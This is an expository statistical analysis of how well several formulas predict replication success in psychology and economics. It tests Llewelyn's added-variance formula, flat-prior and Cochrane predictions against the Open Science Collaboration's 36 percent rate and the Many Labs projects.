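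Sotola fitted the z-curve separately to the studies that had replicated and those that had not, and got expected replication rates of 77 and 38 percent. The gap is evidence that the original P values carry information about which studies will replicate. Sotola considers the estimates a sign of uneven accuracy because the true rates were 100 and 0 percent, but even a good forecaster would not predict those rates, since studies with 40 percent power sometimes replicate and studies with 80 percent power sometimes fail. He is right that the method cannot give a probability for a single study.

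An older method, the p-curve, estimated the power of the same 163 studies at 99 percent. The method assumes that all the studies have the same underlying effect, which is false for a mixture of memory experiments and personality surveys.

### Assumptions that could bias the forecasts

The assumption that true effects are independent of standard errors is doubtful, because researchers who expect a small effect often recruit more people. Large studies would then report smaller effects than small studies even if journals published every result. Because of this pattern, the fitted model would overestimate selective publication and put too many true effects near zero, so its replication probabilities would be too low.

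The gamma curve is also hard to check on such small samples. For economics, the estimated shape parameter is 1.43 with a standard error of 1.28, so the data are consistent with anything from effects concentrated at zero to a peak well away from zero. Vu and Faridani got similar replication probabilities when they also used the replication results in the fit, which is somewhat reassuring.

They also developed a version that needs neither assumption. It estimates selective publication from sudden jumps in the number of published results at the significance thresholds, and it assumes no particular distribution of true effects. This version needs thousands of results, so they applied it to 21,740 tests from 684 articles in leading economics journals. For a P value of 0.05, the predicted replication probability was 0.34 in randomised trials and between 0.43 and 0.50 in three kinds of observational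 study. The observational studies have much larger samples, and across all seven literatures the probability rises steadily with the median sample size. No replication project covers these articles, so nobody has compared the predictions with observed outcomes.

None of the models includes p-hacking. Vu and Faridani argue that it matters little, because changing a P value from 0.06 to 0.049 barely changes the replication probability. Even between P values of 0.10 and 0.05, the probability differs by only 3 to 6 percentage points. This argument applies only to small changes in the P value. If a researcher tries twenty analyses of a useless treatment and reports the one that gives 0.03, the economics curve would give a replication probability above 25 percent, when the true probability is 2.5 percent.

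## Testing the predictions on the Open Science Collaboration's 36 percent

The corrected forecasts by Pawel and Held and by Vu were both too high for psychology. Llewelyn's added-variance formula seems to do much better, because two separate calculations with it gave results within two percentage points of the observed 36 percent. Whether this supports the formula depends on the numbers he enters into it, and therefore on how the project chose and sized its replications.

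### How the project set its sample sizes

Between November 2011 and December 2014, the Open Science Collaboration offered volunteers articles from the 2008 issues in small batches, starting with the first 20 in each journal, to limit teams' choice of studies. Teams claimed 111 of the 158 eligible articles and finished 100 replications by the deadline. Many of the unclaimed studies needed macaques, people with autism or a brain scanner.

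By default, a team repeated the last experiment in the article, because the first is often a preliminary demonstration. It then chose one key result from that experiment, usually a t-test, an F-test or a correlation. The 36 percent describes one result per article, which was not always central to the article's argument.

Each team calculated how many participants would give an 80, 90 or 95 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original estimate. The project required at least 80 percent and encouraged more. Planned power averaged 92 percent, with a median of 95, although corrections to the calculations left three replications below 80 percent, the lowest at 56. If all 97 original studies with significant results had estimated their effects exactly, about 89 of their replications would have succeeded.

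This rule mainly enlarges the replications of borderline results. For 92 percent planned power, an original study with a P value of 0.05 needs a replication almost three times its size, one with a P value of 0.001 needs a replication of about the same size, and one with a P value of 0.0001 needs a replication three quarters of its size. Across the project, the median degrees of freedom rose only from 54 to 68.

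### Counting the successes

The original authors presented 97 of the 100 results as positive and the other three as showing no effect. Four of the 97 had P values between 0.0508 and 0.0567, and the project counted them as significant because the original authors had.

Of the 97 positive results, 35 (36.1 percent) were significant again in the same direction. One of the three null results also had a significant replication, so 36 of the 100 replications were significant. Both proportions round to 36 percent, and the literature uses them interchangeably. The project's confidence interval, 26.6 to 46.2 percent, is the exact interval for 36 out of 100. For 35 out of 97 it would be 26.6 to 46.5 percent, a difference too small to affect the comparisons here.

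| Criterion | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replication significant in the original direction | 35 of 97 | 36% |
| Replicating team judged that the result replicated | 39 of 100 | 39% |
| Original estimate inside the replication's 95% interval | 45 of 95 | 47% |
| Original and replication significant when pooled | 51 of 75 | 68% |

The teams' own judgments almost always agreed with the significance criterion. The pooled figure is the highest, but any exaggeration in the original results also inflates it.

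The interval criterion allows a direct check on sampling error. For 73 pairs, the project could calculate how often the replication's interval should contain the original estimate if both studies measured the same effect without bias. The expected figure was 78.5 percent and the observed figure was 41.1 percent, so sampling error cannot account for all the disagreement. The average effect also fell by half, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20, and the original effect was larger in 82 of 99 pairs.

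### Llewelyn's two matches

Llewelyn's first calculation starts from the mean P value of the original studies, 0.028, which corresponds to a z-value of 2.20. The added-variance formula gives

Φ(2.20/√2 − 1.96) = 0.342

This is 34.2 percent, compared with the observed 36.1. The flat-prior formula gives 57 percent for the same P value.

His second calculation doesn't use the P values. He assumes that the original researchers planned their studies for 80 percent power, so that the expected effect was 2.8 standard errors. As in his sample-size calculations, he adds three equal variances, for the researchers' guess, the original study and the replication, so the combined standard error is √3 times that of a single study:

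Φ(2.8/√3 − 1.96) = 0.367

Llewelyn calls this 36.7 percent "surprisingly close" to the observed rate.

The project's confidence interval contains both of his figures and excludes the flat-prior 57 percent. But any formula that gives a value between about 27 and 46 percent would pass the same test, as would a guess that a third of the studies would replicate. The Cochrane distribution, for example, gives 35 percent for a P value of 0.028, although it has a different prior and a different threshold for success.

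The data also cannot show which of Llewelyn's two calculations is better. A project would need about 2,900 replications to distinguish a true rate of 34.2 percent from one of 36.7 percent with 80 percent power at the usual 0.05 significance level. A project with 97 replications can distinguish only larger differences, such as 36 percent from 57 percent.

### One average for 97 different studies

The checks that follow are new calculations, which neither Llewelyn nor the project made. They apply the published formulas to the project's published counts.

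Llewelyn makes a small error in attributing the mean P value of 0.028 to the 97 significant studies. It covers 99 originals, including the three that reported no effect. The largest P value is 0.912, and that one study adds 0.009 to the mean. The Open Science Collaboration also gives the quartiles of the 99 values (0.00042, 0.0069 and 0.023), which imply that the mean for the significant originals was at most about 0.019. For that P value the added-variance formula gives 38 percent, still a good match for the observed 36 percent.

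Using a mean P value at all causes a much larger error. Suppose one original study has a P value of 0.001 and another has 0.05. Their mean is 0.0255, for which the formula gives 0.35. But the formula gives 0.64 for the first study and 0.28 for the second, so on average 46 percent of such studies should replicate. Averaging the P values first hides the strong result, because values near 0.05 dominate the mean and a P value of 0.001 adds almost as little to it as one of 0.00001.

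Many of the project's original results were this strong. Of the 97 positive findings, 32 had P values below 0.001. In the subset of 68 psychology studies that Vu and Faridani use, 44 percent had P values of 0.005 or lower. The median P value of 0.0069 is about a quarter of the mean that Llewelyn used, and his formula gives a predicted replication frequency of 48 percent for that median.

The quartiles and the project's counts by P value divide the 97 original studies into six groups. If every study had the highest P value that its group allows, the added-variance formula would predict that 47 percent replicate. If every study had the lowest, it would predict 62 percent. The formula's prediction is therefore roughly one half, and even 47 percent is just above the project's confidence interval.

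The Cochrane distribution also predicts too many successful replications when we apply it study by study. We estimate from the project's counts and the shares in Vu and Faridani's subset that roughly 32 original studies had P values up to 0.001, 11 between 0.001 and 0.005, 10 between 0.005 and 0.01, and 44 above 0.01. The Cochrane replication probabilities for these four bands fall from 0.86 to 0.37. Together they predict 55 successes (57 percent), 20 more than the 35 observed.

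### Allowing for the size of the replications

The equal-sample version of the formula also does not account for the project's sample-size rule. For an original P value of 0.028, 92 percent planned power requires a replication about 2.3 times as large as the original. With that larger sample, Llewelyn's version for unequal samples gives 45 percent instead of 34.2 percent.

| Prediction | P = 0.028, same size | P = 0.028, 2.3 times the size | All 97 P values, same size |
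|---|---|---|---|
| Added-variance formula | 34% | 45% | 47% to 62% |
| Cochrane distribution | 35% | 55% | 48% to 62% |
| Flat-prior formula | 57% | 78% | 67% to 77% |
| Observed | 36% | 36% | 36% |

Only the first column contains a match for the observed 36 percent, and that column assumes, unlike the actual project, that all 97 original results were identical and that the replications were the same size as the originals. If we use the 97 P values and give each replication the size needed for 92 percent planned power, the added-variance formula predicts between 53 and 64 percent. Vu's prediction for psychology, 54 percent, is near the bottom of that range.

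The formula's limit for a successful replication is a P value of 0.0056 when the sample sizes are equal. A quarter of the project's replications had P values of 0.0075 or lower, so at most a quarter could have met this limit. Leonhard Held (2019), in *The assessment of intrinsic credibility*, reanalysed 99 of the pairs at a range of significance levels and found that about 17 percent of the replications were significant at the strictest level, 0.0001. The success rate by the formula's limit was therefore between about 17 and 25 percent. This range is only approximate, because the limit changes with the relative size of the replication.

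### A prediction that needs no results

Llewelyn's second calculation uses no P values, so it avoids the problems with the mean P value. But for the same reason, it gives 36.7 percent for any field in which researchers plan for 80 percent power, and it cannot account for the rates above 60 percent in the economics, social science and philosophy projects.

The result also depends on the assumption that the original researchers planned for 80 percent power, for which Llewelyn offers no evidence. If they had planned for 90 percent, the calculation would give 46 percent, at the upper edge of the confidence interval.

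The calculation also describes a different group of studies from the one the project replicated. It gives the chance that the replication of a planned study will be significant, whatever the first study found. In Llewelyn's model, only 51 percent of studies planned in this way would be significant the first time. But 97 percent of the published findings that the project replicated were positive, and a replication is more likely to be significant if the first study was. If we keep Llewelyn's three variances but count a replication as successful when its own P value is 0.05 or lower, as the project did, the predicted frequency is 69 percent even without selecting studies that were significant the first time.

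### Where the failures were

A single overall rate can match a formula even if the formula is wrong for most of the individual studies. The Open Science Collaboration counted successes by original P value, which allows a rough test of calibration. It reports 26 successes among the 63 originals with P below 0.02, and 20 among the 32 with P below 0.001. Subtracting the second group from the first gives the second row of the table. The predictions assume replications the same size as the originals, and each predicted range covers the P values in its row.

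| Original P value | Replicated | Observed rate | Added-variance formula | Cochrane distribution | Flat-prior formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 20 of 32 | 63% | over 64% | over 64% | over 83% |
| 0.001 to 0.02 | 6 of 31 | 19% | 38% to 64% | 38% to 64% | 60% to 83% |
| 0.02 to 0.04 | 6 of 23 | 26% | 31% to 38% | 32% to 38% | 53% to 60% |
| Above 0.04 | 2 of 11 | 18% | 27% to 31% | 28% to 32% | 48% to 53% |

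(The rows add up to 34 successes, one fewer than the project's total.)

For the strongest original results, the added-variance formula and the Cochrane distribution are both roughly compatible with the observed rate, given the wide margin of error with 32 studies. For P values between 0.001 and 0.02, both predict far too many successes. Only 6 of 31 replications succeeded, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 7 to 37 percent, so its upper end is just below the lowest prediction in that row. Replication size can't explain the shortfall, since the sample-size rule made nearly all of these replications larger than the original studies.

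The overall 36 percent is an average of 63 percent for originals with P values below 0.001 and 22 percent (14 of 65) for the rest. The added-variance formula predicts at least 36 percent for the second group. Selective publication that depends only on the P value cannot explain this shortfall, because Vu and Faridani proved that it does not change the replication probability at a given P value. The remaining explanations are p-hacking, real differences between the original and the replication, or a larger share of near-zero effects than in the Cochrane trials.

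Held also found that the original P value predicts replication success better at a stricter limit. He works out how sceptical a prior would have to be to make a result not quite significant, and calls the result intrinsically credible if it would be surprising even under that prior. At the 5 percent level, this requires a z-value of at least 2.77, the same number as Llewelyn's threshold because both are 1.96 times √2. Held, however, applies it as an extra requirement on the original result. Depending on the significance level, between 43 and 75 percent of the intrinsically credible originals replicated, compared with 32 to 47 percent of all the significant ones.

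Other features of the studies also predicted success. Half of the cognitive psychology findings replicated (21 of 42), but only a quarter of the social psychology findings did (14 of 55). Tests of a main or simple effect, such as a difference between two groups, replicated in 23 of 49 cases, and tests of an interaction, in which one factor changes the effect of another, in 8 of 37. The project attributes the gap between the two fields partly to weaker original effects in social psychology, and perhaps partly to the repeated measurements on each participant common in cognitive experiments. A formula that uses only the P value can account for the strength of the original result, but not for any remaining differences in replication rate among studies with the same P value.

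### Replications in the opposite direction

Checking the predictions against the direction of the replicated effects avoids the disputed threshold. The added-variance and flat-prior formulas give the same probability, Φ(z/√2), that a replication of equal size has the same sign as the original. This probability averages at least 96 percent across the project's 97 positive results, so no more than four replications should have had the opposite sign.

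According to the supplement to the Open Science Collaboration's paper, 17 replications found an effect in the opposite direction from the original. Even if all three null originals were among them, at least 14 of the positive results reversed sign. The formulas give an expected number of four or fewer, so this is very unlikely to be chance, and using larger replications for the weaker originals should have made reversals even rarer.

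The Cochrane distribution does better because it allows for small true effects. For replications of equal size, it predicts between 7 and 10 reversals, closer to the observed number but still too low. The flat prior therefore describes these psychology studies poorly, whichever significance threshold is used. Llewelyn takes the 36 percent as support for his assumptions, including the flat prior.

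### How much imprecise originals explain

Some of the failures may be only weak evidence against the original findings because the original estimates were too imprecise for a clear prediction. A prediction interval can account for this by giving the range in which a replication's estimate should fall if the two studies differ only through sampling error. Spence and Stanley (2016), in *Prediction Interval*, show how to calculate one for means, correlations and standardised differences from the original estimate and the two sample sizes.

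In 2016, Prasad Patil, Roger Peng and Jeffrey Leek calculated 95 percent prediction intervals around the project's original estimates and found that 77 percent of the replication estimates fell inside them. This is about twice the 36 percent that reached significance, so around 40 percent of the replications missed significance but were still statistically compatible with the original estimate.

The 77 percent differs from a usual replication rate because a replication can easily fall within a wide prediction interval. For replications of equal size, the interval includes zero whenever the original z-value is below 2.77, and for replications with 92 percent planned power, whenever the original P value is above about 0.016. At least a third of the project's original studies had intervals that included zero, so a replication that found no effect at all would have counted as consistent with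 them.

Even by this lenient standard, 23 percent of the replications fell outside their intervals, when sampling error alone should have put only 5 percent there. Sampling error should also make replication estimates larger than the originals as often as smaller, but four fifths were smaller. In the project's own analysis, the drop was larger when the original study was less precise. Selection for significance produces this pattern, because a small study can reach significance only with a large estimate.

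In *Evaluating Replications* (2016), Uri Simonsohn responded to a dispute between the Open Science Collaboration and critics led by Daniel Gilbert. He argued that the Collaboration had counted inconclusive replications as failures while the critics had counted them as successes, and he proposed a third category for them.

His own test, Small Telescopes, checks whether the replication rules out every effect that the original study could reasonably have detected. The benchmark is the effect that the original had a one in three chance of finding significant, which is 1.53 mmHg for the blood-pressure trial. Suppose a second trial with 274 patients, the number needed for 90 percent planned power, has a standard error of 0.60 mmHg. If it finds 0.5 mmHg, its estimate is significantly below 1.53, so the replication fails conclusively. If it finds 0.9 mmHg, its estimate is not significantly different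 from either zero or 1.53, so the replication is inconclusive.

Simonsohn applied this test and a Bayesian alternative to the project's data, and both classified about 30 percent of the replications as inconclusive. He summarised the result as about 40 replications that succeeded, 30 that failed and 30 that were inconclusive. The number of failures is less certain, because his test classified 25 percent of the replications as conclusive failures and the Bayesian one classified 37 percent. Simonsohn says that several of the disagreements between the tests concern borderline cases.

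He also found faults in both sides' interval criteria. The project asked whether the original estimate lay inside the replication's interval. Most published estimates of real effects are somewhat exaggerated, so large enough replications will exclude nearly all of them. The critics asked whether the replication's estimate lay inside the original's interval. The interval for a false positive with a P value of 0.049 stops just short of zero, so about half of all replication estimates would fall inside it.

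The inconclusive replications do not reconcile a prediction of one half with the observed 36 percent. The models in this literature forecast how many replications will be significant, and their forecasts already account for replications that miss significance because of noise. An inconclusive replication therefore counts as a failure when checking the forecast, whatever it means for the original finding.

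Daniël Lakens, a member of the project, looked for signs that the replications had too little power, which he had expected because the original estimates were clearly exaggerated. When he corrected a subset of 73 original studies for apparently missing studies, their average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.28. He therefore thought that 89 expected successes was too many, and that the observed 35 was a better result than it seemed.

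Low power, however, would produce many P values just above 0.05 and gradually fewer at higher values. Lakens instead found that many of the replications' P values were below 0.05 and the rest were spread roughly evenly above it, as expected from a mixture of well-powered tests of real effects and tests of effects near zero. The project's own test gave only weak evidence that any of the 64 nonsignificant replications had missed a real effect (P = 0.048).

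With only about 100 replications, the shape of the distribution is uncertain, and a small real effect is hard to distinguish from none. But a mixture of this kind would explain why 63 percent of the strongest original results replicated and only 22 percent of the others did. It would also explain why so many replications reversed the direction of the original result, since a replication of a zero effect has an even chance of doing so. If all the reversals came from effects of exactly zero, about 30 of the 97 positive findings would have been of such effects.

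## Testing the predictions on the Many Labs projects

The Open Science Collaboration repeated each finding only once, so a failure to replicate may be due to chance alone. The Many Labs projects almost rule this out because dozens of laboratories run the same experiment and pool their data. Comparing two groups in a pooled sample of 6,000 people gives a standard error of about 0.026 standard deviations, whereas several of the original studies had standard errors of 0.25 or more. If the pooled sample shows no effect, either the original estimate was badly wrong or the original study measured a different true effect.

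These data can also distinguish between the formulas, whose predictions differ most for very large replications. Llewelyn doesn't use them for this. He mentions Many Labs in one sentence, as a further sign that Goodman's approach predicts too many successes, and gives no figures.

### Which findings replicated

In the first project, Klein and colleagues tested 13 effects at 36 sites, which had between 79 and 1,329 participants and a median of 103. Ten effects replicated clearly. An eleventh, imagined contact, is the claim that people who imagine meeting a Muslim stranger become more willing to have contact with Muslims. Its pooled effect was d = 0.13, compared with 0.86 in the original study. (Cohen's d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations.)

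Two effects failed to replicate. In the original flag-priming study, people who saw photographs containing an American flag gave more conservative answers afterwards. In the original currency-priming study, a faint picture of banknotes behind a questionnaire increased support for the existing social system. Neither effect appeared in the pooled data, even among participants who did the priming task before any other. The replication rate is therefore 77 percent if imagined contact counts as a failure and 85 percent if it counts as a success. For the 12 findings with a known original effect size, the median effect fell from about 0.75 in the original studies to 0.51 in the replications.

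*Many Labs 2* repeated 28 findings with much less success. According to slides by its lead author, Klein (2018), the teams worked in 16 languages and ran each study in at least 60 samples. The average was about 6,600 participants per finding. Fifteen of the 28 findings (54 percent) were significant in the original direction, and 14 of those 15 had P values below 0.0001. The median effect fell from 0.60 to 0.15, and nine pooled effects were in the opposite direction from the original.

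The projects probably differ largely because of the findings they chose. *Psychology, replication & beyond* notes that the first project's organisers included some effects because earlier replications had already succeeded. Each finding still tests the formulas, which are meant to work from the original result alone.

### Predictions for a very large replication

For a very large replication, the flat-prior formula gives the chance that the original estimate has the right sign, while the added-variance formula still requires an effect of 1.96 times the original study's standard error.

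| Original P value | Flat-prior formula | Cochrane distribution | Added-variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | over 0.999 | over 0.99 | 0.91 |

For an original P value of 0.05, Pawel and Held's shrinkage without heterogeneity gives a 0.95 probability of success in a huge replication. So every method here except Llewelyn's predicts that nearly all significant findings will succeed in such a replication.

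*Many Labs 2* contradicts that prediction. Only 15 of its 28 findings replicated. Even if all the originals had a P value of exactly 0.05, the weakest evidence that still counts as significant, the flat-prior formula would predict 27 successes and the Cochrane distribution 26. The added-variance formula comes close to the observed 15 only under this assumption, when it predicts 14. It would predict 20 if all the P values were 0.01, and about 21 or 22 if they were spread like those in the Open Science Collaboration's sample.

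The match also depends on the formula's high threshold. For an original study with d = 0.60 and P = 0.05, the formula requires a pooled effect of at least 0.60. In *Many Labs 2*, 16 of the 28 pooled effects were below 0.20.

The flat prior explains the nine reversals just as poorly, because it predicts fewer than one, and the Cochrane distribution predicts at most two. Replication Index, the blog of the z-curve's developer Ulrich Schimmack, points out that small studies can produce many reversals even if no true effect is exactly zero. If every study had about 10 percent power, a quarter of the replications would change sign. That may account for some of the reversals in the Open Science Collaboration's data, but it is a weaker explanation here, because with 6,600 participants in two groups, a true effect of 0.05 would produce a reversed estimate only about 2 percent of the time. Most of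 the nine true effects must therefore be very close to zero or opposite in sign to the original estimates.

### A check with the original P values

We can test the formulas finding by finding on the first Many Labs project. Klein and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval for 12 of the 13 original effects. Dividing each interval's width by 3.92 gives the standard error, which we then use to calculate the z-value and an approximate P value. The comparison below is a new calculation, and its last column applies to a replication of unlimited size.

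| Effect | Original d | Original P value | Pooled d | Sites with a significant result | Added-variance prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | 0.93 | below 0.001 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% | 0.99 |
| "Allow" or "forbid" wording | 0.65 | below 0.001 | 1.96 | 97% | 1.00 |
| Implicit and stated maths attitudes | 0.93 | below 0.001 | 0.79 | 94% | 1.00 |
| Gain or loss framing | 1.13 | below 0.001 | 0.60 | 86% | 1.00 |
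| Sex difference in maths attitudes | 1.01 | below 0.001 | 0.53 | 71% | 0.99 |
| Norm of reciprocity | 0.16 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 36% | 0.85 |
| Low or high answer scales | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.49 | 67% | 0.81 |
| Gambler's fallacy | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 83% | 0.73 |
| Imagined contact | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 11% | 0.65 |
| Currency priming | 0.80 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 3% | 0.56 |
| Flag priming | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0% | 0.52 |
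| Sunk costs | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 50% | 0.39 |
| Quote attribution | unknown | unknown | 0.32 | 47% | none |

The flat-prior formula gives each of the 12 findings a probability of success of at least 0.95. It predicts 11.9 successes in total, the Cochrane distribution predicts 11.7, and the added-variance formula predicts 9.5. Ten findings had a significant pooled effect in the original direction. Allowing for the actual sample sizes lowers the flat-prior and added-variance totals by only about 0.1. The chance of two or more failures under the flat prior is then about 2 percent.

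The added-variance formula is therefore the closest of the three here. Its Brier score is also better than the flat-prior formula's, 0.10 against 0.16, but only because of the two priming studies. On the other ten findings, which all replicated, the flat-prior formula scores better, with less than 0.001 against 0.06. The added-variance formula's success again depends partly on how replications are counted. Imagined contact counts as a replication because its pooled effect of 0.13 is significant, but the formula's own threshold for that finding is about 0.71. Only eight findings clearly exceed their thresholds, and sunk costs is almost exactly at its threshold.

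Llewelyn's formula gives a better total because its low probabilities allow for findings with hardly any true effect. A prior with a large share of effects near zero would also allow for them, without changing the meaning of significance. It would fit the pattern of failures better, because the pooled effects of flag and currency priming are indistinguishable from zero, rather than moderate effects that fell short of a high threshold.

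The column for single sites shows how often each particular study replicates, which the Open Science Collaboration's design could not show. The rate ranges from 0 to 100 percent across the 13 effects and averages 57 percent, well below the pooled rate, because a typical site had only about 100 participants. The three findings with original P values between 0.02 and 0.05 replicated at 0, 3 and 11 percent of sites. A predicted replication probability of 0.29 or 0.50 for such a P value can be right as an average over many findings, but it does not match the rate for any of these three.

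### The dispute over chance failures

In March 2016, *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (Gilbert, King and colleagues, 2016), published in *Science*, relied on the first Many Labs project to criticize the Open Science Collaboration's conclusions. It argued that the Collaboration had compared its results with the wrong benchmark. A true finding can fail to replicate because of sampling error, but the replications also differed from the originals in population and procedure. For example, one original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon.

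To measure both sources of error together, they took the 574 site results from Many Labs, counting the four anchoring questions separately. They treated each result in turn as the original study and counted how many of the other sites' estimates for the same effect fell inside its 95 percent confidence interval. Overall, 65.5 percent did. They concluded that if all 100 original findings had been true, more than 34 replications would still have failed by chance. The Open Science Collaboration's rate on the interval criterion was 47 percent, which left only a modest gap to explain.

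Lakens (2016) went through the code behind this figure. The usual 83 percent chance that one study's interval contains another's estimate applies only when the two studies are the same size. In Many Labs, the largest site's narrow interval would contain the smallest site's estimate only 36 percent of the time, while the smallest site's wide interval would contain the largest site's estimate 94 percent of the time. Lakens concludes that the 65.5 percent results largely from unequal site sizes and has no meaning for the Open Science Collaboration's data.

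He is right that the figure does not transfer, but the main reason is real variation between sites, not unequal sample sizes. With the 36 actual sample sizes and identical true effects, the expected figure would be about 81 percent. The remaining 15 points come from real variation, which is concentrated in a few effects. I² is the share of the variation in site estimates that sampling error does not explain. The I² values imply that about 53 percent of estimates should fall inside another site's interval for the four anchoring questions and the "allow" or "forbid" question, and about 78 percent for the other eleven results. The flag and currency effects have an I² of zero.

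Anderson, Bahník and colleagues made the same point in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (2016). The Many Labs sites varied most on the largest effects, which replicated, and least on the small ones, which did not. Gilbert and colleagues had therefore applied the variation seen in robust effects to findings whose effects had shrunk almost to zero. In about half of the cases they counted as failures, the second site had found a larger effect than the first, whereas only 5 percent of replications in the Open Science Collaboration's data had intervals entirely above the original estimate.

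Gilbert and colleagues also argued that the Open Science Collaboration's method would have given Many Labs a low replication rate. Only 195 of the 574 site results (34 percent) fell inside the confidence interval of the published original, although 85 percent of the findings replicated in the pooled data. They attributed the difference to the greater power of pooling. However, the 34 percent uses the interval criterion and the 85 percent uses the significance criterion. By the interval criterion, only 6 of the 15 pooled estimates with a known original interval pass (40 percent). In five of the nine failures, the pooled effect was larger than the original. Flag priming passes because its pooled estimate of 0.03 lies just inside the original interval of 0.01 to 0.99.

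Anderson and colleagues also objected that the 85 percent depends on a small, hand-picked set of findings. Many Labs 3 used a similar design to repeat 10 effects at 21 sites, and its success rate was only 30 percent.

### Whether better protocols would have helped

Gilbert and colleagues ended their comment by discussing the quality of the replications. Before collecting data, the Open Science Collaboration had asked the original authors whether they endorsed the planned method, and 69 percent did. The endorsed replications succeeded 59.7 percent of the time and the others 15.4 percent. Gilbert and colleagues inferred that replications that copied the original method poorly had biased the project towards failure. They noted that the confidence interval for the 59.7 percent rate (47.5 to 70.9) includes their benchmark of 65.5 percent.

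Anderson and colleagues replied that the unendorsed group contained 18 authors who had not responded and only 11 who had raised concerns. Authors who doubted their own finding may also have been less willing to endorse a replication, which would produce the same correlation. The project's ratings of how closely each replication resembled its original were almost unrelated to success (r = 0.015). Of the six mismatches that Gilbert and colleagues described, the original authors had recommended or endorsed three, and a fourth was in a study that had replicated.

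Endorsement was not assigned at random, so these data cannot settle the question. Anderson and colleagues proposed revising the rejected protocols until the original authors accepted them, then rerunning the studies. Many Labs 5 (Ebersole and colleagues, 2020) came close to this. It repeated ten of the Open Science Collaboration's replications whose original authors had raised concerns beforehand. Several laboratories ran each study with both the old protocol and a new, peer-reviewed one, with a median total of about 1,280 participants per finding.

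The revised protocols made almost no difference. The median correlation was 0.05 with the new protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. These ten findings should have been the best cases for the argument about poor protocols, but expert review did not restore the effects. The result doesn't show that the other 90 replications were faithful.

### What heterogeneity between sites can explain

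In both Many Labs projects, effect sizes varied far more between effects than between samples. In the first project, differences between effects accounted for about 75 percent of the variation in effect sizes, and differences between samples for about half a percent. In *Many Labs 2*, 11 of the 28 effects varied more between samples than chance would explain, and nearly all of those were among the largest effects. The standard deviation of the true effect size across samples, τ, exceeded 0.20 for only one effect and was around 0.10 for eight others.

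Variation of this size can't account for the failures. An original study with d = 0.60 and a P value of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.31. If the true effect is the same everywhere, the flat-prior formula gives a very large replication a 0.975 chance of success. With a τ of 0.10 the chance falls to 0.969, and with 0.20 to 0.95. τ would have to be about 6, ten times the original effect, to lower the chance to the 54 percent observed in *Many Labs 2*.

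Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, examined 68 effects from 13 multi-laboratory projects, including the first three Many Labs projects. The test for heterogeneity was not significant for 48 of the effects (71 percent). The projects would usually have detected medium or large heterogeneity, but they had on average only a 43 percent chance of detecting a small amount (an I² of 25 percent), so many of these 48 effects may vary a little between laboratories.

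Differences in measurement also explain why large effects should vary more. Suppose two traits have a true correlation of 0.50, and three sites measure them with different precision, so that they recover 60, 70 and 80 percent of it. The sites will find correlations of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. If the true correlation is zero, all three will find zero. Small differences in setting can change the size of a real effect, but they rarely reduce a substantial effect to zero.

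Several authors think the projects understate heterogeneity. McShane, Tackett and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*, argue that a design meant to eliminate variation cannot show how much there usually is, and that finding any despite such a design is notable. Goldberg and van der Linden, in *The Importance of Heterogeneity in Large-Scale Replications*, argue that the variation in *Many Labs 2* matters for failed replications and for power. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* reports that the samples in *Many Labs 2* differed little in culture and gave little power to detect cultural differences. Its reanalysis with other measures of culture found slightly larger effects but largely supported the project's conclusions.

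The stronger objection is that the original study may differ from the protocol that all the sites share. If that protocol lacks something the effect needs, every site will find the same weak result and measured heterogeneity will be close to zero. Stanley and Doucouliagos (2019) cite a set of experiments in which results varied little across exact repeats but a great deal across different versions of the same experiment (I² = 79 percent).

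*The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* describes replications of a study of how people learn categories. The original effect was d = 1.49, and the first replication, by Lewis and Frank, found 0.17. Over four more replications, they removed a handful of small differences between their method and the original, and the effect rose to 0.71.

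Even the best version recovered only about half of the original effect, so the original estimate was probably exaggerated as well. Changes to the materials can explain less of the shortfall for flag and currency priming, because the original authors supplied the materials for both and the American versions were almost identical to the originals. The materials for some other effects changed more. The reciprocity question, for example, originally concerned communist reporters but concerned North Korean ones in the replication, and its pooled effect was nearly twice as large as the original.

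## What a match between prediction and observation can show

The Many Labs projects gave each finding its own clear outcome, so a formula could predict the right number of successful replications and still be wrong about flag priming. Most comparisons in this literature instead use one number for a whole collection of studies, usually the Open Science Collaboration's 36 percent. Researchers have published several incompatible accounts of psychology that lead to that number.

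### Two ways to get 36 percent

Suppose all 97 positive findings are real, but the true effects are smaller than the original estimates, so the replications have 36 percent power instead of the planned 92. About 36 percent of the replications will then succeed.

Now suppose that only 38 percent of the findings are real, that their original estimates are exactly right, and that the other effects are zero. The real ones replicate 92 percent of the time, and the others succeed 2.5 percent of the time by chance:

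0.38 × 0.92 + 0.62 × 0.025 = 0.365

Larger samples would solve the problem in the first scenario. In the second, the replications are already large enough, and the problem is that researchers test too many wrong ideas or accept weak evidence for them.

The fall in effect size hardly helps to choose between the two scenarios. A replication with 36 percent power has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.60, and one with 92 percent power has a ratio of 3.37. In the first scenario the true effects are therefore 48 percent as large as the original estimates, and in the second they average 38 percent. The project found that replication effects were about 50 percent as large as the originals.

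The scenarios differ more in what they imply about other features of the data. Wilson and Wixted (2023), in *On the Importance of Modeling the Invisible World of Underlying Effect Sizes*, report that 73 percent of the nonsignificant replications still found an effect in the original direction. The table compares this and other observations with what each scenario implies if all its replications follow the sample-size rule exactly.

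| Feature | All effects real, 36% power | 38% of effects real, 92% power | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replications that succeed | 36% | 36.5% | 36% |
| Average replication effect relative to the original | 48% | 38% | about 50% |
| Failures with an effect in the original direction | 91% | 51% | 73% |
| Replications with P of 0.0001 or lower | 1% | 11% | about 17% |

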